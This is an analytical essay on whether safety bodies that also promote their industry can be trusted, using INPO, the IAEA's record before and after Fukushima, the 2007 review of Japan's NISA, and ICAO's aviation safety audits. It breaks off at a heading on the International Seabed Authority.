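The standard explanation of INPO's success comes from Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). According to Rees, each utility ran its plants much as it pleased before Three Mile Island. The accident convinced managers that one careless company could ruin the rest, and INPO turned that fear into common professional standards and peer pressure. Rees calls this communitarian regulation. It closely resembles the 400-reactor example, with INPO as the body that takes everyone's losses into account.

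Utilities had money as well as reputation at stake in each other's safety. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that US liability law had made the plants each other's insurers, because all of them had to contribute if one caused damage above a certain amount. The industry's mutual insurer also charged lower premiums to plants with good INPO grades, and a utility that left INPO would probably have lost its cover.

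A government regulator also backed INPO. In December 1984, INPO inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where they had found employees asleep on the job. The utility did too little in response, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission eventually ordered a shutdown. An INPO panel condemned the utility's plan for restarting, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. This was INPO's most famous success, but it came more than three years after the first reports and required an order from an agency with legal power.

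Fewer emergency shutdowns and lower radiation exposure suggest that INPO helped, although regulation became stricter at the same time. Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists have accused INPO of inspecting some plants too leniently and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. INPO also keeps its grades from the public, so people may never learn that a nearby plant received a 4.

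Shared risk did not produce anything similar for offshore oil. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote drilling standards while also lobbying for oil companies. For years, until the Deepwater Horizon disaster, it persuaded the Minerals Management Service not to make safety management systems compulsory, although many of its members already used them in the North Sea. It also opposed changes to incident reporting that would have helped identify risks.

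This contrast is awkward for defenders of mixed mandates. Wallace describes INPO as "not an advocate", and other organisations lobbied for nuclear power on the utilities' behalf. If anything, INPO is a successful example of separating safety work from promotion. Rees's account shows that companies with a stake in growth can support strict safety work, but not that the body doing that work should also promote the industry.

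The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) extended the model to other countries by sending experts from one company to review another's plant. It has never had INPO's advantages. Its members work under many regulators and liability laws, and they have no common insurer to charge poor performers higher premiums.

The owner of the Fukushima plant belonged to WANO. A month after the accident, WANO's chairman, Laurent Stricker, said the industry had been overconfident, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011). WANO's reviews had concentrated on how companies ran their reactors and did not cover design weaknesses. Safety reviews also often assumed that only one reactor at a site would fail at a time, but three melted down at Fukushima. Because WANO had a duty of confidentiality, a company could ignore its reviewers without the public or other governments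 hearing about it. Stricker proposed releasing WANO from that duty when an operator failed to fix problems.

### Believed safety and actual safety

Voters and investors cannot judge the chance of a meltdown for themselves, so they rely on what governments, companies and experts tell them. The industry's growth therefore depends directly on how safe people believe reactors are. In the long run, fewer accidents should raise public confidence. In the short run, a promoter can also raise it by telling people not to worry, which is much cheaper than rebuilding seawalls or replacing control systems. For this reason, critics who accept that promoters care about accidents still doubt that they will always fix problems rather than just reassure the public.

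The 400-reactor example shows how reassuring the public can remove a promoter's own reason to pay for safety. Suppose a €20 million publicity campaign persuades the public that any future accident is a local problem. An accident would then cost each of the other 399 plants €2 million instead of €10 million. Installing the safety measure at one plant would now save the industry 0.002 × (1,000 + 399 × 2), or about €3.6 million, so the industry body would no longer think it worth €5 million, even though it would prevent as many accidents as before.

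A promoter is most tempted to play down safety problems just after an accident. Governments are deciding within weeks whether to cancel reactors, while repairs to the remaining plants will take years and might prevent an accident that would never have happened anyway. Listing weaknesses at other plants during those weeks may help the promoter's opponents, while attributing the accident to special local causes may save some of the projects.

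After Chernobyl, the IAEA tried to reassure the world about nuclear power. The industry's sales were at stake, and so, on Roehrlich's account, was the agency's safeguards bargain, which depended on countries continuing to want reactors. The reassurance instead strengthened the suspicion that the agency was biased.

Some of the agency's statements look too reassuring in hindsight. In its report on 1987, the IAEA expected the new attention to safety to benefit nuclear power in the long term. It also found no significant change in public and political acceptance in most member states, which is hard to reconcile with the opinion figures from Finland and the later fall in construction. In 1991 experts on a study the agency had organised found no illness in the contaminated areas that they could attribute directly to radiation, although they warned that thyroid tumours might become more common.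 A year later, doctors in Belarus reported a sharp rise in thyroid cancer among children.

Reassurance about radiation is sometimes accurate, and exaggerated fear also does harm. A body responsible only for safety would also have had to tell worried people when the danger was small, but it would have been easier to believe. Farsetta, writing for a group that monitors public relations, quotes a nuclear engineer who dismissed the agency as being "in the business of promoting nuclear energy". People can raise that objection to true statements as well as false ones, so the mixed mandate can lead them to reject accurate information.

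The agency eventually made its promotion of nuclear power less visible. This may have been sensible public relations, but it did not remove the conflict of interest, and it made it harder for outsiders to see how much promotion the agency was doing. According to Melina Antonia Buns, another of the roundtable's reviewers, the agency also changed its message. In the 1950s and 1960s it had presented nuclear power as a symbol of development and modernity, and after Chernobyl it presented it as an environmentally friendly source of energy.

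The lower profile did not last. Lederer reports that in October 2026 Grossi told the UN General Assembly that nuclear power was on a par with solar and "safer than every other option". The claim is defensible if it refers to deaths per unit of electricity, though such averages are a poor guide to the cost of the worst accidents. In the same speech he warned that the Zaporizhzhia plant remained in a precarious position. The warning shows that a promoter can deliver bad news, but this danger comes from a war, and admitting it does not reflect badly on reactor builders. Criticism of a reactor design that the agency was helping a country to adopt would be better evidence of independence.

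After Fukushima, ministers and officials recommended making plants safer and reassuring the public. The *Chairpersons' Summaries* called for safety reviews of all nuclear plants and suggested publishing the results of international reviews. They also urged better public information to avoid "unnecessary misunderstanding, fear and resistance". Publishing the reviews would inform the public and give governments more reason to fix faults, because their neighbours would read the findings. Secrecy has harmed the industry. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) observes that the public came to associate Chernobyl and Fukushima with corruption and a lack of transparency, and considers lasting public confidence essential to building new plants.

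An agency that only regulates can also be mistaken about how safe plants are. In 1996 POGO, an American watchdog group, found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not checked 389 important safety improvements that plant operators said they had made. Another 76 remained undone at 62 or more plants, although the commission had declared some of the issues "resolved" as early as 1978. Separating regulation from promotion removes one reason for officials to prefer a reassuring answer, but they also like to close files, and inspections cost money.

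### Why safety spending rises after accidents

Some of the delay is reasonable, because accidents provide information. Wallace counts about 400 reactor-years of American experience before Three Mile Island, adding together the years each reactor had operated. If experts had put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, they would have calculated only about a 2% chance of one in that time. The accident would then have given them good reason to suspect that their estimate was too low and that other plants needed more protection.

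New information doesn't explain why safety efforts fade after an accident. If an accident shows that reactors are riskier than people thought, that is still true five years later. Yet the IAEA's budget stopped growing within a few years of Chernobyl, and according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, the US Congress turned against strict nuclear regulation in the 1990s.

Officials' short terms probably weaken their incentive to spend on safety. If the €5 million measure reduces risk evenly over 40 years, a director who expects to leave in four will be in office for only a tenth of the benefit, worth about €1 million to the industry, while the whole cost falls in this year's budget. The incentive also depends on public confidence. After a decade without an accident, people already believe that reactors are safe, so further spending does little for growth and may even make them wonder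 what is wrong. After an accident, a promoter needs to restore their confidence and can justify almost any visible improvement.

Safety measures adopted after major accidents are often improvements. The statistical study *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) found that medium-sized nuclear accidents became rarer after Three Mile Island and that accidents in general became less frequent after Chernobyl. But the changes did not remove the risk of extreme losses. Even assuming that no accident could cost more than Fukushima, the study estimated the expected loss at $1.5 billion a year, with a standard deviation of $8 billion. Losses in most years are far below that average, so a committee looking at recent experience will see little reason to spend more on safety.

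The IAEA was again short of money in 2026, while it forecast rapid growth for the industry. The United States and China, which together owe about 45% of its budget, were paying late, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June Grossi warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon. Carlson and Tilemann (2026) blame a deeper problem, the major contributors' policy of allowing UN agencies no budget growth, and want governments to assess the IAEA's needs on their merits.

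INPO avoids much of this difficulty by charging its members for each reactor they own. Its budget was $99 million in 2010, before Fukushima, or about $950,000 per American reactor. Charging a tenth of that rate for each of the world's 400 or so reactors would raise about $38 million a year, close to what the IAEA spent on preventing accidents worldwide in 2011. The money would grow with the number of reactors and would not depend on how recently there had been an accident. Governments could pay it to a separate safety body as easily as to the IAEA.

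## Whether an agency without enforcement powers is worth capturing

Even with more money, the IAEA could not close a dangerous plant. Defenders of its mixed mandate argue that because it has so little power over safety, its promotional role has little to corrupt. A company can gain a great deal by influencing a national regulator, which can refuse a licence, impose a fine or order a shutdown. The IAEA has no such power, except that it can suspend its own assistance.

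But advice can also be worth bending if enough people follow it. Suppose that a new flood barrier would cost plant owners €100 million in each country. Owners who talk their national regulator out of requiring it save €100 million. Now suppose that the IAEA is deciding whether to recommend the barrier, and that its recommendation would tip the decision in a share w of the N countries with nuclear plants. If C is the cost in each country, persuading the agency to leave the barrier out saves the owners

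V = N·w·C.

About 29 countries had nuclear plants in 2011. If the recommendation changes the decision in 1% of them, softening it is worth €29 million to the owners, much less than softening one national rule. At 5%, it is worth €145 million, more than softening one national rule. No single company would collect all of this, though a firm that exports reactors to many countries might collect much of it. The defence therefore depends on the agency having little influence as well as no formal power.

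### What the agency cannot compel

The agency has long wanted more authority. Hibbs traces its attempts to make the safety standards legally binding to the 1960s. The Convention on Nuclear Safety made it the secretariat for the parties' meetings but gave it no power to make rules or verify that states follow them.

The IAEA conducts safety reviews by invitation. Between 1988 and 2009, its teams reviewed the operation of five Japanese nuclear power stations, each time at the request of the company that owned the station. None of the teams went to Fukushima Daiichi, according to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter in the final report of the Japanese government's Investigation Committee on the accident there.

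The agency also leaves national regulators to rate how serious their countries' accidents are, using a numerical scale it introduced in 1990. Japan first put Fukushima at level 5, treating each reactor as a separate event. A month after the accident, it counted them together and raised the rating to 7, the highest. According to Brumfiel's April 2011 article in *Nature*, *Nuclear Agency Faces Reform Calls*, the sudden change confused the press and alarmed the public.

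Fukushima gave the agency a chance to gain more authority. In April 2011 its head of nuclear safety, Denis Flory, said that member states would decide how far to change the system (AFP, *IAEA may discuss revised mandate in June*, 2011). In June the Director General, Yukiya Amano, proposed that UN experts carry out random reviews of power stations (BBC, *Nuclear watchdog wants new safety checks after Fukushima*, 2011). The agency also suggested reviewing 10% of the world's 440 or so reactors within three years, a pace at which it would have taken thirty years to review them all.

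Some governments would not accept even this. Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) compares successive drafts of the plan. The agency dropped the 10% target and the random selection. A later draft had countries "commit to periodically invite peer reviews", but the next only "strongly encouraged" them to host reviews voluntarily. The agency also deleted a sentence calling the proposals a significant step forward. According to DW's *'Too weak'* (2011), the version the Board approved in September let the agency check a plant only "upon request" of the country involved.

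The journalist Fredrik Dahl reported that the United States, India, China and Pakistan resisted compulsory outside inspections, while Germany, France, Switzerland, Singapore, Canada and Denmark wanted a stronger post-Fukushima action plan. Diplomats blamed American pressure in particular, according to Energy Daily's *Post Fukushima UN action plan approved*, and Switzerland called the resulting plan "a considerable step backwards". The General Conference still endorsed the plan unanimously (IAEA, 2011).

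Commercial interest does not explain this split very well. France and the United States both export reactors, but they took opposite sides. Denmark and Singapore had no nuclear plants to open to inspectors, so strict rules placed no burden on them. The governments that resisted stressed the responsibility of national authorities. The IAEA's own staff, who also promote nuclear power, had proposed the tougher measures, and member states made them back down.

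### Influence over the standards

An industry or government that wanted to use the IAEA could still try to influence the wording of a standard, the verdict of a review, or what the agency says during an accident.

An IAEA safety standard generally takes two to three years to write. A committee of national representatives approves a plan and then a draft, member states comment, and a higher commission approves the revised text. The Board adopts the main requirements, and the Director General can issue the more detailed guides. In June 2011, Japan's seats on both the reactor safety committee and the higher commission were held by NISA, a regulator within Japan's industry ministry. A regulator that is too close to its industry at home can therefore bring that industry's preferences into the writing of international standards, whether or not the IAEA itself promotes nuclear technology.

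The agency's guide on flood hazards shows how open the process is. Work on it followed a 2005 workshop in India, where the Indian Ocean tsunami had flooded a nuclear plant. Japan's delegation included people from its power companies, but NISA missed the meeting because it was dealing with an earthquake at home. Japanese experts later helped lead the drafting, and the guide included part of a Japanese method for estimating tsunamis. NISA's technical support organisation paid for further work on how to apply it.

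The 2010 draft gave strong advice. It recommended waterproofing as an extra layer of protection, and more cautious design for sea walls than for the plant itself. The Investigation Committee found that the officials responsible at NISA and its support organisation had given these passages no attention.

The agency's advice on power failures was also better than Japanese practice. An IAEA guide advised designers to consider a complete loss of power even where the grid and emergency supplies were reliable. Since 1977, Japan's guide had considered only short blackouts of about 30 minutes, and the authorities left longer ones to the companies' discretion. Morimoto and Sawada (2021), in *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body*, a commentary first published in Japanese in 2011, count this among the root causes of the accident, although they are not certain that a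 stricter rule would have prevented it. In both cases the standard was sound and Japan was free to disregard it. This supports the defenders' claim that the agency has little influence, but it gives little reason to be pleased with the agency.

### The 2007 review of Japan's regulator

A review's verdict may be more tempting to influence than a standard, because a government can quote it to its critics. In June 2007 ten experts from nine countries, with two IAEA staff, spent six days examining NISA. André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French nuclear regulator, led them. Japan had asked them to consider only power plants and to leave out radiation protection. They reviewed NISA's self-assessment and documents, held interviews and watched one inspection. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes the exercise as "neither an inspection nor an audit"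 but a way for regulators to learn from each other.

The IAEA's standards required a regulator to be "effectively independent" of bodies that promote nuclear technology. NISA belonged to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, the part of the industry ministry that promoted nuclear power. The reviewers nevertheless found NISA "effectively independent" of that agency because the law required the minister to put safety first whenever it conflicted with promotion. They suggested that Japan could make the independence clearer in its legislation in future, but a suggestion is milder than a recommendation.

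The reviewers thus treated a minister's legal duty as proof of independence, although the same minister signed the reactor licences and ran the ministry that promoted reactors. Their own findings gave them reason to doubt this. Many NISA officials were career staff of the ministry who moved between its departments every few years. Companies had covered up incidents. Japan had no legal rules for accidents worse than its plants were designed to withstand, because the authorities considered the plants safe enough. Companies prepared for such accidents voluntarily. The reviewers suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach to these accidents.

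They also said that NISA's programme for managing relations with companies and the public reflected best practice. Their main worry was that NISA seemed to overrule the companies instead of listening to them, and they urged it to build mutual trust.

Some of the advice was more critical. The reviewers recommended that Japan clarify the roles of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, a second body that checked NISA's work. They wanted better training for inspectors and asked NISA to make sure companies learned from accidents abroad. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted a later IAEA team, said that the 2007 reviewers had raised problems with inspections "but Japan never took action" (the Associated Press's *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law*, 2016).

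Japan used the praise in its report to the other parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Fifth Review Meeting* (2010) repeats the reviewers' three favourable main findings and says that NISA is working on their advice, but its summary of the review omits the suggestion about independence. A few pages later, under the heading "Establishment of effective separation", the government explains why NISA is independent of the body that promotes nuclear power. NISA wrote the report with help from that body and from the federation of Japan's electric power companies.

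Reviewers normally return after about two years to see what has changed. In August 2009 NISA invited them back for February 2010, but in November it asked the IAEA to postpone the visit, and the IAEA agreed. NISA officials told the Investigation Committee that they had made little progress and wanted to be confident of their answers first. By March 2011 Japan had still not sent a new invitation.

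NISA had a fair excuse for not having another review sooner. Sixteen days after the first one ended, an earthquake struck the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, which the reviewers had visited. It shook one reactor about two and a half times as hard as its designers had assumed, and checking the country's plants kept NISA busy for years. But in 2007 and 2008 Japan accepted three IAEA missions about the earthquake. It was willing to let foreign experts study the damage to its reactors well before it was ready for another review of its regulator.

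The review also left out nuclear emergencies, which later mattered a great deal. By 2011 IAEA teams had used the agency's standard on such emergencies in reviews of eight other countries, including France, Germany and the United States, but not in Japan.

A voluntary review can work when the regulator wants criticism. In 1992, debris at Sweden's Barsebäck plant partly blocked the supply to an emergency cooling pump, a problem that no country's safety reviews had considered. The head of the Swedish regulator asked the government to have an international committee examine the regulator's competence. Morimoto and Sawada recount that the committee found many undocumented procedures, and that the regulator introduced a new management system in response.

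After Fukushima, a commission that reported to the Japanese parliament concluded that the relationship between NISA and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, amounted to "regulatory capture" (Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*). A later American study agreed and called the industry ministry "an aggressive advocate" of nuclear power, according to Science 2.0's *Fukushima Report Questions US Nuclear Safety Culture* (2014).

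The government's own inquiry was less critical of NISA's independence. It thought the Nuclear Safety Commission's checks had practically ensured it, and put more weight on overwork, frequent staff changes and a habit of dealing with one accident at a time. Since Japanese investigators with far more evidence partly repeated the 2007 verdict, it was an understandable one for outsiders to reach in six days. But the parliamentary commission contradicted those investigators, while the IAEA's reviewers had no rival body to contradict them.

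In 2016 another IAEA team found that NISA's successor, which is separate from the industry ministry, had demonstrated "independence and transparency" (IAEA, 2016). That was probably right, but the IAEA had also called NISA effectively independent, so readers could not have distinguished the two regulators from its main conclusions alone.

It is hard to say how much damage the 2007 verdict did. No reactor's permission to run depended on it, and Japanese critics had questioned NISA's independence since 2001 without success. A blunt verdict would have helped them, but the government ignored the IAEA's mild advice and might have ignored harsher advice too.

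### The first weeks of the Fukushima accident

The IAEA contacted Japanese regulators within hours of the earthquake on 11 March 2011, but it did not hold a press conference until 14 March, and its experts did not begin work on the ground for a week. Brumfiel describes many of its briefings as lists of temperatures, pressures and radiation readings with little context. Its website repeated Japanese government statements. Olli Heinonen, a nuclear expert at Harvard University, said that the agency should have given its own assessment and sought the information it lacked.

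Some of the delay was unavoidable. Andreas Persbo, an arms control specialist, pointed out that people trying to stop a meltdown will not pause to fill in a form for the IAEA. He suggested that automatic systems could send the agency data from the plant, if governments were willing. But missing data would not explain why the agency said so little about the meaning of the readings it did have.

People outside Japan badly needed an independent view. Japanese authorities were playing down the accident, while American regulators on the scene described a frightening worst case. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear nonproliferation specialist, thought a more outspoken IAEA could have cleared up some of the confusion. He added that another voice would make everything worse if it was incompetent.

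The World Health Organization (WHO), which has no mandate to promote nuclear power, spoke more clearly. When radioactive iodine reached worrying levels in Tokyo's tap water, the WHO said there was "no immediate health risk" to adults in the city. The agency that promotes nuclear power published figures. A critic of mixed mandates might have expected that agency to reassure people and the WHO to warn them.

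A more serious accusation concerns Iitate, a village near the plant. In a 2012 Greenpeace report, the antinuclear advocate Arnie Gundersen claimed that the IAEA had followed the Japanese government's position there instead of its own radiation measurements. Nuclear Engineering International repeated the claim without vouching for it. If the claim is true, the agency put good relations with a government ahead of radiation protection, but that doesn't show whether it also wanted to protect the industry.

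### Loyalty to the industry or dependence on governments

The agency may defer to a country like Japan because it wants nuclear power to succeed, or because it depends on governments for money, information and invitations. The two motives usually lead to the same behaviour, since a government with many reactors also wants to protect its industry. Separating promotion from safety would remove only the agency's wish for nuclear power to succeed.

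Most of the evidence from Fukushima points to dependence on member states. In 2011 Japan paid 12.4% of the IAEA's regular budget, the largest share after the United States, and Amano was a former Japanese diplomat. An agency that mainly wanted to protect the industry would have had good reason to issue confident reassurances in March. The IAEA instead repeated the Japanese government's statements and read out numbers, which looks more like caution about contradicting a member.

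The IAEA also criticized Japan more bluntly once the government was ready to listen. In 2007 the agency's reviewers thought the law could perhaps be clearer. In May 2011 the government agreed to let an IAEA team examine the accident, and the team told Japan it needed to overhaul its regulatory system (The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth*, 2011). The agency had the same promotional mandate on both occasions. The comparison is imperfect because three meltdowns had made the faults much harder to overlook, but loyalty to the industry does not explain why the agency became blunter just when the industry was most vulnerable.

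A separate safety agency would depend on governments in the same way and would probably borrow its reviewers from national regulators. Regulators who take turns examining each other may hesitate to write the kind of report they would not want to receive. Lacoste's agency in France, for example, had hosted the first full review of this kind a year before he led the team to Japan.

Duncan Snidal, an international relations expert at the University of Oxford, suggests another reason for the IAEA's weakness. Countries want the World Health Organization's assessments during an epidemic because the disease threatens all of them, but they are reluctant to give the IAEA too much authority because it also looks for secret weapons programmes. If he is right, a body that handled safety but not weapons inspections might get more cooperation than the IAEA does. Moving the promotional work elsewhere would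 not help.

Loyalty to the industry may still matter in cases that are harder to detect, such as when a reviewer softens a criticism because colleagues are helping the same country plan a reactor. Reviews of countries that are building their first reactors with the agency's help would be a better test of this than the 2007 review of Japan, which already had a large industry of its own.

### Proposals for a stronger agency

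By March 2011, Najmedin Meshkati of the University of Southern California, who has studied nuclear plants and accidents around the world, had argued for more than two decades that the IAEA needed more power to monitor them. "We need to overhaul IAEA," he said that month (The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan nuclear crisis sparks calls for IAEA reform*). In September, French president Nicolas Sarkozy called for compulsory inspections and a rapid action force to contain nuclear disasters (Eco-Business' *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan*).

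Findlay wants a smaller change. He concludes that the agency is mostly effective and does not need a dramatic overhaul, but that it has failed to use all the authority it already has. He also thinks it missed an opportunity after Fukushima to push for greater safety.

The postponed review of NISA is a good example of the agency not using authority it had. In June 2011 Amano said publicly that he would like to send reviewers back to Japan the following year. Eco-Business' *Japan's nuclear regulatory reform may be easier said than done* reports that a NISA official called this rare, because the agency normally waits for a country's consent. The agency's legal powers had not changed since late 2009, when it agreed to the postponement, so it could have said then that it was ready to come and that Japan was not.

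James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accepted that the agency had performed badly in March 2011. But he called proposals for it to enforce global safety standards or take control in an emergency "insane". He told Brumfiel that governments might feel that "safety is not our responsibility", and that a plant's operators often know better what to do in a crisis than officials who have never worked there. He also doubted that countries would ever give up control over their reactors.

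Hibbs reports similar objections from member states. The IAEA's own safety principles make each state responsible for overseeing its nuclear installations, and an international regulator could blur that responsibility. A binding minimum standard might also be harder to improve, because every change would need broad agreement.

Acton's objection is convincing against an agency that would take command of a damaged reactor. People from Vienna would arrive late and know less about the plant, and everyone would lose time working out who was in charge. The objection is weaker against compulsory reviews. Safeguards inspectors already visit nuclear plants under binding agreements, and governments still account for their own nuclear material. American utilities likewise remained responsible for their reactors while the industry's own inspectors graded them. If a reviewer can enter a plant and publish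 the findings but cannot license or close it, the operator and the government remain as responsible as before.

The agency could also gain influence without new powers over plants. It could publish its own rating of an accident alongside the government's and name countries that had put off a follow-up review. Member states might punish it by cutting its budget or refusing to invite its reviewers.

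### Why the defence weakens as the agency gains power

Any of these reforms would also make the agency more worth capturing. In the flood barrier example, softening a recommendation that changes the decision in 1% of countries is worth €29 million to the owners. If all 29 countries had to follow the recommendation, softening it would be worth €2,900 million.

The benefit to the public grows in the same way. If the barrier prevents harm worth B in each country that builds it, a sound recommendation is worth N·w·B. If an agency's advice rarely changes a decision, its bias does little harm, but its sound advice also does little good. Its defenders therefore can't credit it with improving safety and also excuse its conflict of interest on the grounds that it has little influence.

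The IAEA's influence is already greatest where a country is planning its first reactor and has little expertise of its own. Hibbs observes that people may suspect their government of hiding something if it refuses to host a review, so a favourable verdict can help a project go ahead. A company hoping to sell that country a reactor would have a lot to gain from a lenient review, even though the IAEA cannot license the plant.

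The agency could reduce this risk now by keeping staff who have helped to plan a country's nuclear programme out of reviews of that country's regulator. Governments that want to give the agency stronger powers would need to go further and first settle what its promotional role should be. If Amano had won the random reviews he sought in 2011, reactor owners in 29 countries would have had a new reason to care who chose the reviewers and whether that person was also responsible for helping the industry grow.

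## Mixed mandates in civil aviation and deep-sea mining

When governments refused compulsory reviews of their nuclear plants in 2011, they had already accepted compulsory reviews in aviation for more than a decade. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, audits how well each country supervises its airlines, airports and air traffic control. ICAO also has a mixed mandate. Article 44 of its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, requires it to foster the development of international air transport, ensure the "safe and orderly growth" of civil aviation and promote flight safety.

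The International Seabed Authority, in Kingston, Jamaica, controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, it must organise the mining (Article 153), share the proceeds fairly among countries (Article 140) and protect the marine environment (Article 145). Royalties from mining could one day pay for all of the Authority's work, whereas ICAO gains hardly any extra money from more flights.

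### How ICAO audits a country

ICAO writes safety standards, but national authorities license pilots and inspect aircraft. The audits therefore examine the authorities, not the airlines. ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)* explains that auditors assess whether a country has the eight "critical elements" of safety oversight, which include aviation laws, enough trained inspectors and a working system for fixing the faults that inspectors find. By January 2025 the programme had covered 187 member states, which oversee 99% of international traffic, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP*.

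The country first answers a long list of standard questions and sends in its evidence. For a full audit, a team then visits the aviation authority, interviews its staff and reads its files. The auditors might ask how the authority decided that an airline could maintain a new type of aircraft, and check whether the inspector who approved the airline had any training on that type. They may also visit an airline or airport to see whether conditions there match the authority's records.

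The auditors mark each answer as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The country's score, which ICAO calls "effective implementation", is

score = 100 × satisfactory answers ÷ questions that apply.

A country with 420 satisfactory answers to 600 questions scores 70%. Every question counts equally, so a high score can hide a dangerous gap.

According to ICAO's paper for its Assembly, the agency carried out 97 audit activities from 2022 to 2024, some of them remote checks or workshops, and postponed ten at the request of the countries concerned. At that pace, the average country would have one activity about every six years, so some scores are well out of date. Governments also have some control over the timing, much as Japan did when it postponed the IAEA's return visit to the Japanese nuclear regulator.

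ICAO's report on those three years gives an average score of 68.67%, but only 56.05% for accident investigation. By January 2026 the world average had risen to about 70%, compared with 66.6% for Asia and the Pacific and 76.25% for Fiji, according to FBC News' *Fiji tops global aviation safety* (2026). Asian Aviation reports that the greatest weaknesses are in fixing known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff, and carrying out regular inspections. Staff shortages also held back some regulators in the IAEA's Model Project on radiation protection.

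### Publishing the scores and flagging serious concerns

ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* now lets anyone look up a country's scores in each category and compare them with the world average. Governments were slow to accept this openness. For the first round of audits, which ended in 2004, 162 countries agreed to publish something, but 87 of them released only an executive summary. ICAO later warned that it would publicly name any country that had not agreed to release results by March 2008. Even then, many governments chose the least revealing option, which was to publish only a chart of their results. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) counted 14 countries that had done this and 47 more that had agreed to.

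Besides scoring countries, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" when a country lets someone use a licence or approval without meeting the minimum requirements, which creates what ICAO calls "an immediate safety risk". For example, an authority might fail to check an airline's maintenance before letting it carry passengers. The warning is about the country's supervision and does not necessarily mean that a particular airline or aircraft is unsafe.

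ICAO first posts an unresolved concern on a secure website for its member governments, as Business Recorder's *Licensing and training* describes for Pakistan's pilot licences. If the country still does not fix the problem, ICAO tells the public. A committee then decides whether the country has removed the immediate risk. Resolving a concern can take years. ICAO (2019) announced that Haiti had resolved one about how it certified airlines, which auditors had raised in December 2012.

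After an audit, the country draws up a plan to correct the faults, and ICAO can send a smaller team to check the results. Nigeria scored 70.12% in 2023, and a follow-up team arrived in April 2026 to examine its corrections, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports a new score of 91.45%. A follow-up mission mainly rechecks faults that the country says it has fixed, so it is much more likely to raise a score than to lower it.

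Countries with poor audit results can get training and expert advice through ICAO, often in projects that they or donors pay for. Small countries can also share inspectors through regional bodies. Here the two halves of ICAO's mandate seem to reinforce each other, because the audit shows what help a country needs and the follow-up shows whether the help changed anything. The IAEA can do something similar, but only if the country invites its reviewers.

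### Why a bad audit is expensive

ICAO cannot fine a country or ground an airline, so the pressure to meet its standards comes from other governments. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention obliges each country to recognise another's aircraft certificates and pilot licences, as long as the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. If the requirements fall short, other countries may turn the aircraft away. The United States rates foreign aviation authorities and blocks new services by airlines from countries whose authorities fail, and the European Union publishes a list of airlines it has banned.

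In early 2015, ICAO's auditors found serious faults in how Thailand certified its airlines. Within months, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December. The Thai government set up a new aviation regulator, separate from the department that ran airports, and had its airlines recertified. ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017.

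However, other governments also make their own safety judgments. In June 2020 Pakistan's aviation minister said that nearly a third of the country's pilots might hold dubious licences. The EU's safety agency suspended Pakistan International Airlines almost at once, before ICAO had declared its concern. ICAO closed that concern in January 2022, but the European suspension lasted until November 2024. A lenient verdict from ICAO would not have been enough to get the airline back into Europe, so there is less to gain from capturing ICAO.

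This threat is stronger than the IAEA's threat to withhold assistance, because a country can have far more money at stake. If its airlines earn €200 million a year from foreign routes and proper inspection costs €8 million, even a 5% chance of losing the routes is an expected loss of €10 million, so the government should pay for the inspectors even if it puts no value on safety. If the routes earned only €10 million, the chance of losing them would have to be at least 80% to justify the cost.

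The threat therefore works best on countries with large international airlines. It gives a government little reason to make domestic flights safer, or to worry about an airline that flies only to places with equally lax rules. Foreign governments can also use safety as an excuse to protect their own airlines, although ICAO's published findings make a weak excuse easier to spot.

None of this pressure depends on ICAO promoting aviation. A body responsible only for safety could publish the same audits, and Japan or the EU could still act on them. Promotion may have helped ICAO attract nearly every country as a member, but any country that wants its airlines to land abroad has a strong reason to accept the common rules anyway.

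### Whether the audits prevent accidents

The scores measure a government's ability to supervise aviation, and a government can improve its manuals and records more quickly than its inspections, so better scores don't necessarily mean fewer crashes. ICAO's latest three-year report includes an analysis of the programme's effect on safety, but ICAO has an interest in finding that its own programme works. Independent evidence is hard to produce because accidents are rare.

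A country with 50,000 departures a year and 2.5 accidents per million departures, roughly the recent world rate, can expect 0.625 accidents in five years. Its chance of having none is e^(−0.625), or about 54%. If an audit led to reforms that halved the risk, that chance would rise to 73%. An accident-free record after an audit is therefore very weak evidence that the audit worked.

Researchers could combine the records of many countries, but they would need to separate the effect of audits from that of newer aircraft, better airports and richer governments. ICAO also chooses many of its visits based on risk. A country that gets a visit after an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year whether or not the visit helps. Comparing countries that received assistance with those that did not has the same weakness, since the neediest countries are more likely to ask for help.

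The cases of Thailand and Nigeria are good evidence that audits can make governments change how they supervise airlines. These changes probably prevent some accidents, because an untrained inspector is more likely to miss a worn part. But the cases don't show how many accidents the programme has prevented, or whether promoting aviation made any difference.

### The Seabed Authority's stake in mining

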